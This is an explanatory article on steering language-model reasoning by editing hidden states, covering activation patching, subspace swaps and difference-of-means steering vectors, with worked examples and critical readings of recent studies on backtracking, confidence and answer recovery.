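# Steering language-model reasoning by editing hidden states: single-site, distributed and trained methods

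## Hidden states, edits and the ways they differ

A large language model usually works through a hard problem in writing before it gives its final answer, producing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The usual ways to change this trace are to reword the prompt or train the model further. Another way, called steering, is to alter the numbers inside the model while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these methods by what they modify. Fine-tuning modifies the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses for every text. Prompting modifies the input, and steering modifies the activations, the temporary numbers that a model computes for one text, so switching off the edit restores the original model.

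Steering requires access to a model's internals, which the companies that run the largest commercial models do not give outsiders. Nearly all the published evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and mostly from fairly small ones.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer changes it. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called a representation or activation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. For a text of 500 tokens, this model computes 16,000 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers.

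Layers do not rewrite the hidden state from scratch. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running hidden state as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is just the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers have written so far. With a normalisation step left out, a layer does this to a hidden state h:

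m = h + Attn(h)

new h = m + MLP(m)

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, 32 of them in the Llama example, which run in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, mixes what it reads from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) operates only on the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. It expands the hidden state into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function, and reduces the result to the original length. Some studies edit the entries of that longer list, called neurons, one by one.

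After the last layer, a matrix converts the final token's hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model then runs again to produce the next token, so a reasoning trace of 800 tokens takes 800 runs.

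This layout explains how far an edit reaches. Adding a vector to the residual stream is the same operation that every layer performs. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever is added persists unless a later layer deletes it. So an edit after layer 15 on one token reaches layers 16 to 32 for that token. It also reaches every later token, because heads at later positions read from the edited one, but it cannot reach earlier tokens. An edit's site, or location, therefore consists of a layer, a component (residual stream, head or MLP) and a token position.

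### The basic edits

The crudest edit throws a hidden state away and puts another in its place:

h → h′

The replacement state h′ usually comes from the same layer of the same model, recorded while the model runs on a different text. Researchers call this activation patching. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced representation fine-tuning, uses an older name, interchange intervention. If the model now behaves as though it had read the other text, the replaced state carried information that matters to the behaviour.

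Addition keeps the hidden state and shifts it:

h → h + a·v

Here v is a steering vector with as many entries as h, and the number a sets the strength. The most common choice for v is a difference of means. The experimenter runs the model on examples with and without some behaviour, averages the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The weights of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, can also serve as v. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the rationale to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. They find support for a weak version, that this is true of some concepts, and substantial evidence against the claim that it is true of all. Even if a direction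 changes behaviour, the model may also encode the concept in other ways.

A more surgical edit swaps only the part of h that lies in a chosen subspace, meaning a small set of directions, and leaves the rest alone:

h → h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The vector s is a hidden state from another run. R is a matrix whose r rows are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Rh gives the coordinates of h along those directions, Rs gives those of s, and Rᵀ maps the difference back into the full space. For example, take states with three entries instead of 4,096. If h = (2, 5, 1), s = (7, 0, 4) and R has the single row (1, 0, 0), then Rh = 2, Rs = 7, and the edited state is (7, 5, 1). Real subspaces rarely line up with single entries. If r equals the number of entries in h, the formula replaces h with s entirely.

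The last family computes the change from h itself:

h → h + f(h)

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses a simple f that multiplies selected entries of the activation by a factor, on the argument that a constant vector ignores how much activations vary between inputs. Another choice of f subtracts h's component along v, which erases that direction. The subspace swap also depends on h, since it subtracts h's existing component in the subspace. ReFT trains f within a small subspace. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, changes weight matrices rather than hidden states.

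### Four independent design questions

Methods for editing hidden states differ in how many sites they edit, which tokens they cover, whether the edit is fixed or depends on the input, and whether it is computed from examples or trained.

According to *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), almost all steering work injects its vector at a single layer, which the experimenters choose with a probe or by trying several. If each token position counted as a separate site, a vector applied at layer 15 to 500 tokens would edit 500 sites. The term "single-site" is therefore more useful for an edit at one layer and one component, however many tokens it covers. An edit at several layers, heads or neurons is a distributed edit.

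Methods differ widely in which tokens they edit. Activation addition, an early steering method, adds its vector at every position. ReFT edits a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt and none of the tokens the model generates. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers at one position, just before the marker that introduces the final answer, to make the model reason for longer or stop sooner. A controller, which is a rule or a small network, can also select positions as the model generates text.

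A fixed edit adds the same vector v for every problem, but its effect can vary. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) stresses that the vector's effect on the next token depends on the hidden state it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum. An input-dependent edit changes the vector itself, and it need not involve training. For instance, *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) groups example hidden states into clusters and builds a different vector for each input from the cluster centres.

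The distinction between computed and trained edits is not sharp. A difference of means takes two averages and a subtraction. A trained edit starts from arbitrary numbers, and an optimiser adjusts them until the edited model scores better on some objective. K-Steer, which *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes among its baselines, falls in between. It trains a classifier on hidden states, then moves each hidden state in the direction that raises the classifier's score. The classifier is trained to recognise a behaviour, but nothing is optimised against what the steered model does. It is therefore more informative to classify edits by whether the training objective includes the edited model's own output.

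"Single-site" and "untrained" are different properties, though they are easily confused because the textbook steering vector has both. Barez and colleagues describe optimisation methods that train a steering direction directly, for instance to maximise task performance, and these methods don't require more than one layer. A code example in ReFT trains a single edit after layer 19 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a distributed but untrained edit, which copies hidden states from a run on a correct prompt into a run on a shuffled one, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. RED, an earlier method that ReFT restates in its own notation, is both distributed and trained, since it learns a scaling and a shift for each layer.

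| Edit | Layers | Tokens | Fixed or dependent on the input | Computed or trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One | All | Fixed | Computed |
| Repeated patch in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* | A chosen layer and all later ones | Final prompt token | Dependent | Computed |
| Code example in *ReFT* | One | Selected prompt tokens | Dependent | Trained |
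| RED | All | All | Dependent | Trained |

### How many numbers an edit contains

A model the size of the Llama model above has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so one steering vector also has 4,096 numbers. A separate vector for each layer brings the total to 131,072, about 0.0016% of the model's 8 billion parameters. A ReFT edit of rank 4, which works inside a four-dimensional subspace, stores two 4 × 4,096 matrices and four more numbers, for a total of 32,772 at one site. This trained single-site edit is about eight times as large as one steering vector and a quarter as large as the computed set for all layers. ReFT can share one edit among several token positions or train one for each, and separate edits for eight positions would have 262,176 numbers.

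These counts measure storage and, for trained edits, how much must be learned, but not how much the edit changes the hidden states. Adding a single vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 1,000 generated tokens changes about 4 million entries of the residual stream, and the experimenter can make those changes as large as desired by raising the multiplier a.

### Forced text and free generation

Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pens at $3 a pen and pays with $100. How much change does she get? A correct trace has three steps: 4 × 6 = 24 pens, 24 × 3 = 72 dollars, and 100 − 72 = 28 dollars.

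Suppose an edit makes the model write + instead of × in the first step. In free generation the model continues from its own output, so it may well write 4 + 6 = 10, then 10 × 3 = 30, then 100 − 30 = 70. The edit changed one token, and the later steps are correct arithmetic on the wrong number it produced.

In a forced-text test, also known as teacher forcing, the experimenter feeds a finished trace to the model token by token. The edit may make + more probable than ×, but the experimenter still supplies ×, then 24, and the trace still ends in 28. The test shows how the edit changes the probability of each next token given the correct text so far, but not what the edited model would have written on its own. The edit's effect on freely written text can be larger or smaller than the test suggests, since the model may carry an early error forward or correct it.

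Forced text is suitable for some purposes, such as recovering the hidden states of an unedited model. LLM Reasoning as Trajectories notes that one pass over a finished trace gives exactly the hidden states the model had while writing it, because each state depends only on the current and earlier tokens. ReFT also trains on forced text. Its optimiser raises the probability of each token in a reference solution, given the correct tokens before it. At test time, the model must instead continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, which is harder.

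Changing one token does not always matter this much. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing some individual tokens with a probable alternative can significantly change the outcome. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses a model's confidence to decide where to branch into alternative solutions. It finds that the most common branching tokens on AIME, an American mathematics competition exam, are digits, variables and operators such as the × in Mia's problem. On the 2024 exam, 83% of the branch points fell inside or right after a key reasoning step, though this does not prove that the token at each branch point decides the answer.

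*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three grade-school word problems in which an edit led Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to choose a better token. The edit weakens a direction that favours words common in general text. In one problem, the unedited model writes a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then leaves out the birthday host. The edited model writes "invited" instead, counts the host and reaches the reference answer. In all three cases, the better token was already the unedited model's second or third choice, so the edit changed a close choice rather than adding a new skill. The paper presents these selected examples as illustrations, and they cannot establish how often this happens.

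### Manner, answer and accuracy

An edit may aim to change how the model reasons, for example how long it reasons or how often it checks itself. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering in one direction raises the scores of words associated with reflection and lengthens the trace, and steering in the other direction does the opposite. Its tables list accuracy separately, as they should, because a longer trace may contain only repetition.

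Other edits try to change the answer or decision itself. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steers a model towards or away from calling an external tool, using vectors built from hidden states from before the first reasoning token. The steering succeeds if the decision flips, and its effect on the length of the reasoning is a separate result.

Accuracy is the hardest target, and a high flip rate is not evidence that an edit improved it. If an edit turns 10 wrong answers right and 10 right answers wrong on a set of 100 problems, it has changed 20 answers but left accuracy the same. Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't show that the traces are better. ReFT's arithmetic tests, like many others, score only the final number or multiple-choice letter, so a trace with two errors that cancel out counts as a correct solution.

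## Replacing activations inside a reasoning trace

Activation patching needs the least preparation of the edits described so far. The replacement state is copied from another run, so there is no need to compute a direction or train anything.

### One patch from start to finish

In the example of Mia's pens, an experimenter asks the model to solve the problem step by step and records the hidden state of every token at every layer. This run, called the donor run, ends in the right answer, 28. In the recipient run, the same model gets the same problem with an instruction to give only the final number. It might answer 76, which is 100 minus the number of pens.

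The experimenter now picks a site, say layer 17 at the last token of the recipient's prompt. Because the two runs contain different text, this position has no obvious match in the donor run. Some studies count generated tokens from the start of the answer, some anchor both runs on a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", and some try every donor token in turn. Suppose the experimenter chooses the donor's token "pens". When the recipient run reaches layer 17 at the chosen position, the software replaces the state it has just computed with the donor's. The model then continues generating with no further edits. Later tokens can attend to both the inserted state and the rest of the prompt, which is unchanged and includes the instruction to give only the number.

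The experimenter then checks whether the new text ends in 28 or, to save compute, measures only the next-token probabilities. Either result means little without a comparison, such as the unpatched recipient, a donor run on a different problem, or a norm-matched random vector, which has the same magnitude as the real state but a random direction.

The procedure needs a suitable donor run for the same problem. Here the donor run already contains the answer, so anyone who wanted to help Mia could read it there. A usable steering method has to work on problems that have no good run.

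### From a reasoning run into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on the 1,319 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test set. For each problem, they took the hidden state of every token in the model's reasoning trace, at every other layer, and patched each state into the last prompt token of a direct-answer run. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when it reasoned and 8.7% when it had to answer directly. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

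For the last two numbers, a problem counts as recovered if at least one patch works, and a 150-token trace allows about 2,400 patches in a 32-layer model. Individual patches succeeded much less often, in 18% to 35% of cases depending on the layer and the model. In Llama, patches worked best in the middle and late layers, with success rates ranging from 18.2% at layer 5 to 32.7% at layer 17. In Qwen, they worked best at the final layer.

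The kind of token mattered more than the layer. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded in 41.8% of cases, patches from people and things in the problem in 36.1%, and patches from operands (the numbers that enter a calculation) in 13.2%. Patches from the first quarter of the trace succeeded more often (33.6%) than those from the last quarter (22.0%). If patches worked by carrying over a finished answer, those from the last quarter should succeed more often.

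The text the model wrote after the patch helps explain this. Llama reached the right answer 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave a bare number, which was hardly better than with no patch. Verb patches led to full reasoning in 30.4% of cases, whereas patches from numeric tokens mostly led to bare numbers. A good part of the effect therefore seems to come from the inserted state overriding the instruction to skip the steps, after which the model works the problem out afresh. Consistent with this, when the model had enough room to write, patching a single layer and relative position in the first quarter of the trace recovered 71% to 80% of the problems, while no location in the later quarters recovered more than 24%.

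Mehrafarin and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that individual states contain information about the solution. The two readings are compatible. Full reasoning was right more often after a verb patch than after a number patch, which a switch into reasoning mode alone would not explain. Bare answers were also right somewhat more often after patches from the last quarter (15.3%) than from the earlier ones (8% to 9%), so late tokens probably carry some of the answer.

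Donor runs that ended in a wrong answer could still supply a useful state. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The donor run multiplied 200 by 0.145, got 29 pears and answered 229. A patch from its token "find" at layer 13 led the model to compute 0.45 × 200 = 90, then 290 pears, then 490 fruits in all, which is correct. For Llama, all but six of the 211 wrong donor runs supplied at least one patch that worked. Successful patches were much rarer with these donors, though, with a median of 8.1% per problem.

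As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each donor state with a norm-matched random vector. Of these, 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content of the state matters for most successful patches. But the control covers only patches that had already worked, and it does not show how many problems random vectors would recover if one success in thousands of attempts per problem were enough. The random vectors still succeeded about 130 times per problem on average.

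### Patching many attention heads together

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) patched the outputs of single attention heads instead of whole hidden states. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems. At the position right after "The answer is", they replaced head outputs in a direct-answer run with those from a run with written reasoning.

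The outcome was the distance between the patched run's next-token probabilities, P, and those of the reasoning run, Q. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is derived from it, is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.693. Patching one head at a time barely changed the JSD. Dura and colleagues then grouped the donor tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and patched them all in one pass. The average JSD fell from 0.3865 to 0.2415. Donor activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the drop.

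This is evidence that the relevant signal is spread over many heads, but the size of the drop overstates the effect because the method chose the heads separately for each problem, using the same divergence that later served as the score. The score also measures nothing past the first token of the answer, so it cannot show whether the patched model would have written a correct solution.

In a second test, the model wrote out its reasoning with the selected heads' outputs set to zero throughout, and accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5%. However, removing heads that the researchers had selected for their response to random activations reduced accuracy to between 12.5% and 28.1%, so some of the chosen heads may be ones that the model needs for any task.

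### Turning a wrong run into a right one

A model can give both right and wrong answers to the same prompt, depending on which token is sampled. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used such prompts to get closely matched donors. When Qwen2.5-1.5B continues "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", it sometimes writes Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes Yangon. The two runs have identical hidden states until the first sampled token. Akarlar sampled 61 prompts 20 times each and found 27 that gave at least two right and two wrong completions. The patching tests used eight of these prompts, with three trials each, and replaced one state immediately after the first sampled token. The outputs were short completions rather than reasoning traces.

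| State inserted into a wrong run | Corrected | 95% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% | 18.0% to 53.3% | 24 |
| From a correct run of another prompt | 12.5% | 5.9% to 24.7% | 48 |
| From another wrong run of the same prompt | 12.5% | 4.3% to 31.0% | 24 |
| None (fresh sample from the prompt) | 10.4% | 4.5% to 22.2% | 48 |

The difference between the matched patch and the fresh samples has a p-value of 0.025. This p-value does not account for the choice of layer, and 33.3% was the best result among 28 layers, which averaged 16.0%. It is also unclear how well the estimate would repeat. Akarlar lists the 33.3% under layer 20 in the table of controls but under layer 24 in the sweep over layers. Layer 20 also appears with values of 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% for what should be the same one-step patch. Variation of that size is unsurprising with 24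 trials.

The reverse patch, from a wrong run into a correct one, led to a wrong completion in 87.5% of trials at the best layer and 68.5% on average. Akarlar concludes that wrong completions are stable and correct ones are fragile. This may be true, but all the reported controls are for patches meant to correct a wrong run. To measure the damage, one would also need to know how often a patch from another correct run makes a correct run go wrong.

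Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, patched activations over a longer stretch of text. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned before each move through a small maze drawn in text characters, with a key to collect and a locked door to open. The donor and recipient were pieces of reasoning that favoured different moves. After each edit, a fixed phrase forced the model to name a move at once, so the experiment did not test free generation.

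The edits covered at most the last 12 reasoning tokens. Replacing the whole state of those tokens at the best layer tested redirected 20.8% of the pairs to the donor's move. Swapping only a low-dimensional subspace produced no intended changes. A rank-1 edit, which adds a single direction associated with the desired move, produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a norm-matched random direction.

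The full replacement changed the move in any direction in 25.0% of pairs. Skipping one attention or MLP block changed it in up to 29.2%, although skipping a block has no intended target. Okcu and colleagues don't report the number of pairs in the replacement test, but these percentages and the 20.8% all correspond to whole numbers out of 24, so there may have been only 24 pairs.

Changing the reasoning text worked far better. In 396 pairs, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another. The model then gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the original move. This is probably because new text changes the activations at every layer, whereas a patch at one layer leaves the earlier reasoning intact, and attention heads in the upper layers can still attend to it. The patch site may also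 have contributed. The researchers chose it because a probe there could detect how settled the decision was, which is a different property from the move itself.

### Stable bands and interchangeable donors

These experiments assume that a successful patch works because of what the donor state contains. *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (Tai, 2026) tested this assumption with prompts that mislead the model. Each prompt surrounded a GSM8K problem with a distracting puzzle, a confident false claim, or worked examples containing wrong answers. The study included only problems that the model solved without this added text but failed with it. The patch replaced the state of the first generated token, or of the first few, at one layer with the corresponding state from a run on the plain problem.

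With 19 to 30 problems for each combination of model and wrapper, the best layer in a sweep could easily be a fluke. Tai therefore split the problems at random into halves, many times over. One half served to find the band of layers where a one-token patch recovered at least 30% of the answers, and the other half served to test it. In three of the six combinations, patches inside the band clearly did better on the held-out half than patches outside it:

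| Model and wrapper | Advantage inside the band, in points (95% interval) | Both halves agree on the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 45.1 (30.2 to 60.3) | 0.0% of splits |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle | 32.6 (19.3 to 43.3) | 33.3% |
| Llama3-8B, puzzle | 17.7 (4.0 to 34.6) | 49.3% |

In the combination with the strongest band, the best layer was different every time. The bands are also wide. For Qwen with the puzzle wrapper, the band runs from layer 10 to the last layer, 27. With the false claims, one-token patches had no useful band in either model. These results are a good reason to distrust any single "best layer" found in a few dozen trials, including Akarlar's.

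Tai then replaced the donor state with random numbers of matching spread or with zeros:

| Model and wrapper | Problems | Same-problem donor | Random | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 30 | 63% | 23% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle | 31 | 61% | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong examples | 15 | 40% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama3-8B, puzzle | 60 | 38% | 47% | 33% |

The real donor clearly beats noise only in the first row. In the last row, noise did at least as well as the real donor, and a donor state from the wrong layer did better than both, at 57%. Since the model could solve all these problems without the wrapper, a patch need not supply anything about the solution. It may work just by disrupting whatever the wrapper has set up, after which the model solves the problem as it normally would. Tai notes that the overlap between donor and noise does not prove them equivalent;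 the samples are too small for that.

The recovery rates also varied between runs. A rerun on 100 problems with Qwen and the puzzle wrapper recovered 47%, but a separate check on 20 problems, with the same layer and patch length, recovered only one.

### Finding information and choosing where to edit

It seems natural to edit the layer where patching has the largest effect, and early work on changing facts in language models took this approach. Researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added noise to the words that name the subject, restored one hidden state at a time from a clean run, and noted which restorations brought the fact back. They then edited weights in the layers where those restorations occurred.

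Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the tracing result for a fact at a given layer was almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would replace that fact with another. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the layer number alone predicted success far better. Their edits changed weights and concerned isolated facts, so the finding may not apply to hidden-state edits during reasoning, though there are good reasons to expect something similar.

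A patch inserts a complete state that the model produced naturally in a donor run, whereas a constructed edit has to produce the useful part of that state by itself. In Okcu and colleagues' results, the full state redirected some decisions, but the single direction did no better than chance. If other tokens also carry the same information, a site that carries it can still be a poor place to change it. An edit can also succeed at a site that held nothing relevant, because whatever it adds to the residual stream reaches all later layers. Where noise works as well as a donor, as in two of Tai's four comparisons, the successful layer may be one where the model is easy to disrupt rather than one where the solution is stored.

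### The dispute over subspace patches

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a subspace swap, though it looks more precise than a full patch, can give a misleading result even when it changes the output exactly as intended.

In a toy example, a model's hidden state has three numbers. For an input x, the state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number equals the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input, so the input affects the output only through the third. The recipient has x = 1, state (1, 0, 1) and output 1. The donor has x = 5, state (5, 0, 5) and output 5.

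Now suppose we swap the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two numbers. The donor's coordinate along it is 5/√2 and the recipient's is 1/√2. The difference, 4/√2, times the direction gives (2, 2, 0), so the edited state is (3, 2, 1). Its output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The edit produces this output by activating a route that the model never normally uses, while the number that normally carries x to the output stays the same. Someone looking only at the output would conclude that this direction carries x.

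Makelov and colleagues found cases of this kind in real language models, in both factual recall and a task that involves identifying a sentence's indirect object. They also linked these cases to the puzzle that Hase and colleagues had described. A rank-1 change to the weights can use the same sort of dormant route to implant a fact in a layer that did not store it. They wanted further evidence before anyone treats such a subspace as the model's own mechanism, but they did not reject subspace patching altogether.

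Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

This dispute matters less for steering a model than for explaining one. An edit through a dormant route is still useful if it keeps working on new text. It may not, because a state such as (3, 2, 1) never occurs in a normal run, and success on the tested examples is weak evidence of how a real model's later layers will respond to such states on other examples. The dispute concerns swaps that succeed, so it doesn't explain why Okcu and colleagues' subspace swap failed.

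### Problems without a donor

A successful patch, tested against noise and other donors, can show that a site carries information that matters in that run. It doesn't show what state to insert at the same site for a new problem. Mehrafarin and colleagues' best location worked for most problems, but each inserted state came from the model's own reasoning about the same problem. In Akarlar's experiment, inserting a correct state from another prompt did little better than no patch.

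Tai came closest to a reusable patch by recording one state from a single plain problem and inserting it into the runs on 31 others, all with Qwen and the puzzle wrapper. This fixed donor recovered 17 of the 31 (55%, interval 38% to 71%), compared with 19 for each problem's own donor and 12 for random numbers (39%, interval 24% to 56%). The intervals for the fixed donor and the random numbers overlap, so the fixed donor's advantage is uncertain. Having the model paraphrase a misleading prompt first is an easier remedy because it requires no access to hidden states. In a related test, paraphrasing recovered 15 of 30 answers, against 18 for patching with each problem's own donor.

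The model could already solve all of these problems. If it fails on a problem even with a plain prompt, there may be no correct run to record. A fixed state from elsewhere can still be inserted at the same site, but it overwrites whatever the model had computed there about the problem.

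## Adding one fixed direction at one layer

Unlike patching, adding a vector keeps what the model has computed at the site and needs no donor run for each new problem. The experimenter builds the vector once and uses it on every problem.

### The recipe

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied the recipe to reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer. They used three models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason like its much larger R1. The steps are:

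1. Label examples. The models wrote traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o marked each stretch where a model backtracked (dropped its approach and tried another), expressed uncertainty, tested an idea on an example or brought in outside knowledge.
2. Compute a difference of means at every layer, in this case between the marked stretches and all the traces. Each stretch starts one token early to catch the point where the model turns to the behaviour.
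3. Choose a layer. Venhoff and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each layer's vector would change the next-token prediction. They took the layer with the highest score, leaving out early layers whose states mostly reflect the current word. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this was layer 12 for all four behaviours.
4. Choose a strength. They rescaled each vector to the average length of the hidden states at its layer. Other studies try several multipliers.
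5. Let the model write, and add the vector at the chosen layer to the hidden state of each new token. Subtracting it should weaken the behaviour.

The score in step 3 measures any change, so a layer can score well just because the vector disrupts the prediction there. Only the steered text can show whether the vector produces the intended behaviour.

The following hidden states are invented and have two numbers each. Before a backtracking sentence the states are (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), which average (4, 2). Before an ordinary sentence they are (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is therefore

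v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1)

Subtracting the average of all six states instead gives (1.5, 0.5), which is half as long but points the same way. Suppose that only the first number, x, affects backtracking, and that the next sentence backtracks with probability 1/(1 + e^(3 − x)). The same vector then has these effects on two different tokens:

| Edit | State at token A | Chance of backtracking | State at token B | Chance of backtracking |
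|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 12% | (5, 2) | 88% |
| Add 0.5v | (2.5, 2.5) | 38% | (6.5, 2.5) | 97% |
| Add v | (4, 3) | 73% | (8, 3) | 99% |
| Subtract 0.5v | (−0.5, 1.5) | 3% | (3.5, 1.5) | 62% |

The second number has no effect on backtracking here. It might represent how far the trace has run, which correlates with backtracking because models tend to backtrack late. The difference of means therefore includes a difference in this number, and every edit changes it along with the part that affects backtracking.

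### More and less backtracking

On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made the three DeepSeek models backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. Venhoff and colleagues report the sizes of these effects only in a plot. They measured how often each behaviour occurred but not whether the answers improved.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where the backtracking direction comes from. They compared the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both models on the same traces and computed a separate difference of means from each model's hidden states at layer 10. The hidden states that worked best came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

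The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically score within about 0.02 of zero. Training for reasoning therefore seems to have linked backtracking to a direction that the base model already had.

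Ward and colleagues checked whether the vector works simply by promoting the word "Wait". They used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that turns final hidden states into token scores, skipping the layers in between. A vector that promoted "Wait" directly would give a clearly positive score to tokens containing "wait" or "but", and the base model's layer-10 vector did not. Vectors from later layers gave those tokens clearly positive scores but steered less well.

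This rules out only the direct route. The steered model does write "Wait" more often, so its later layers must somehow turn the vector into that word, which the base model's later layers evidently don't do.

However, the direction is present throughout ordinary traces and is a poor detector of backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that work together. Random noise also raised the share of "Wait" somewhat, though much less than the vector did. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model.

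### Two directions for one behaviour

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. These models often reach an answer, backtrack and then reach it again. In 84% to 89% of traces, a model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average.

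They computed two directions, one for confidence and one for commitment. For confidence, they interrupted the trace after each proposed answer and had the model complete the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones. For commitment, they subtracted the average hidden state at earlier proposals from the average at the final proposal, after which the model stops reasoning.

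In the middle layers where the confidence direction works best, the two vectors are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. Even so, both change the chance that the next token is a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". In this test, Cheng and colleagues edited a single token and measured the next-token probabilities:

| Model | Direction | Backtracking, in points (subtract / add) | Stated confidence, 0 to 9 (subtract / add) |
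|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1 Distill 32B | Confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1 Distill 32B | Commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence direction strongly affects both measures, but the commitment direction barely affects stated confidence. Increases in stated confidence are small partly because many ratings are already near 9. The figures may also slightly overstate the effects, since each is the best result on the test examples from five versions of the vector.

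The two vectors probably work in different ways. The logit lens maps the negative commitment direction to words such as "However" and "But", so this vector may work partly by directly making those words more likely. For Olmo, it maps one end of the confidence direction to "questionable" and the other to "flawless". If two nearly unrelated directions can change the same behaviour, a vector that changes backtracking is not necessarily *the* backtracking direction, or one that the model normally relies on.

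The effect carried over to free generation. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence vector after an early proposal, the rest of the trace was 1,323 tokens shorter on average and contained 4.2 fewer proposals. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. For each model, they picked a strength that kept accuracy roughly constant, so these results don't show how an untuned strength would affect accuracy.

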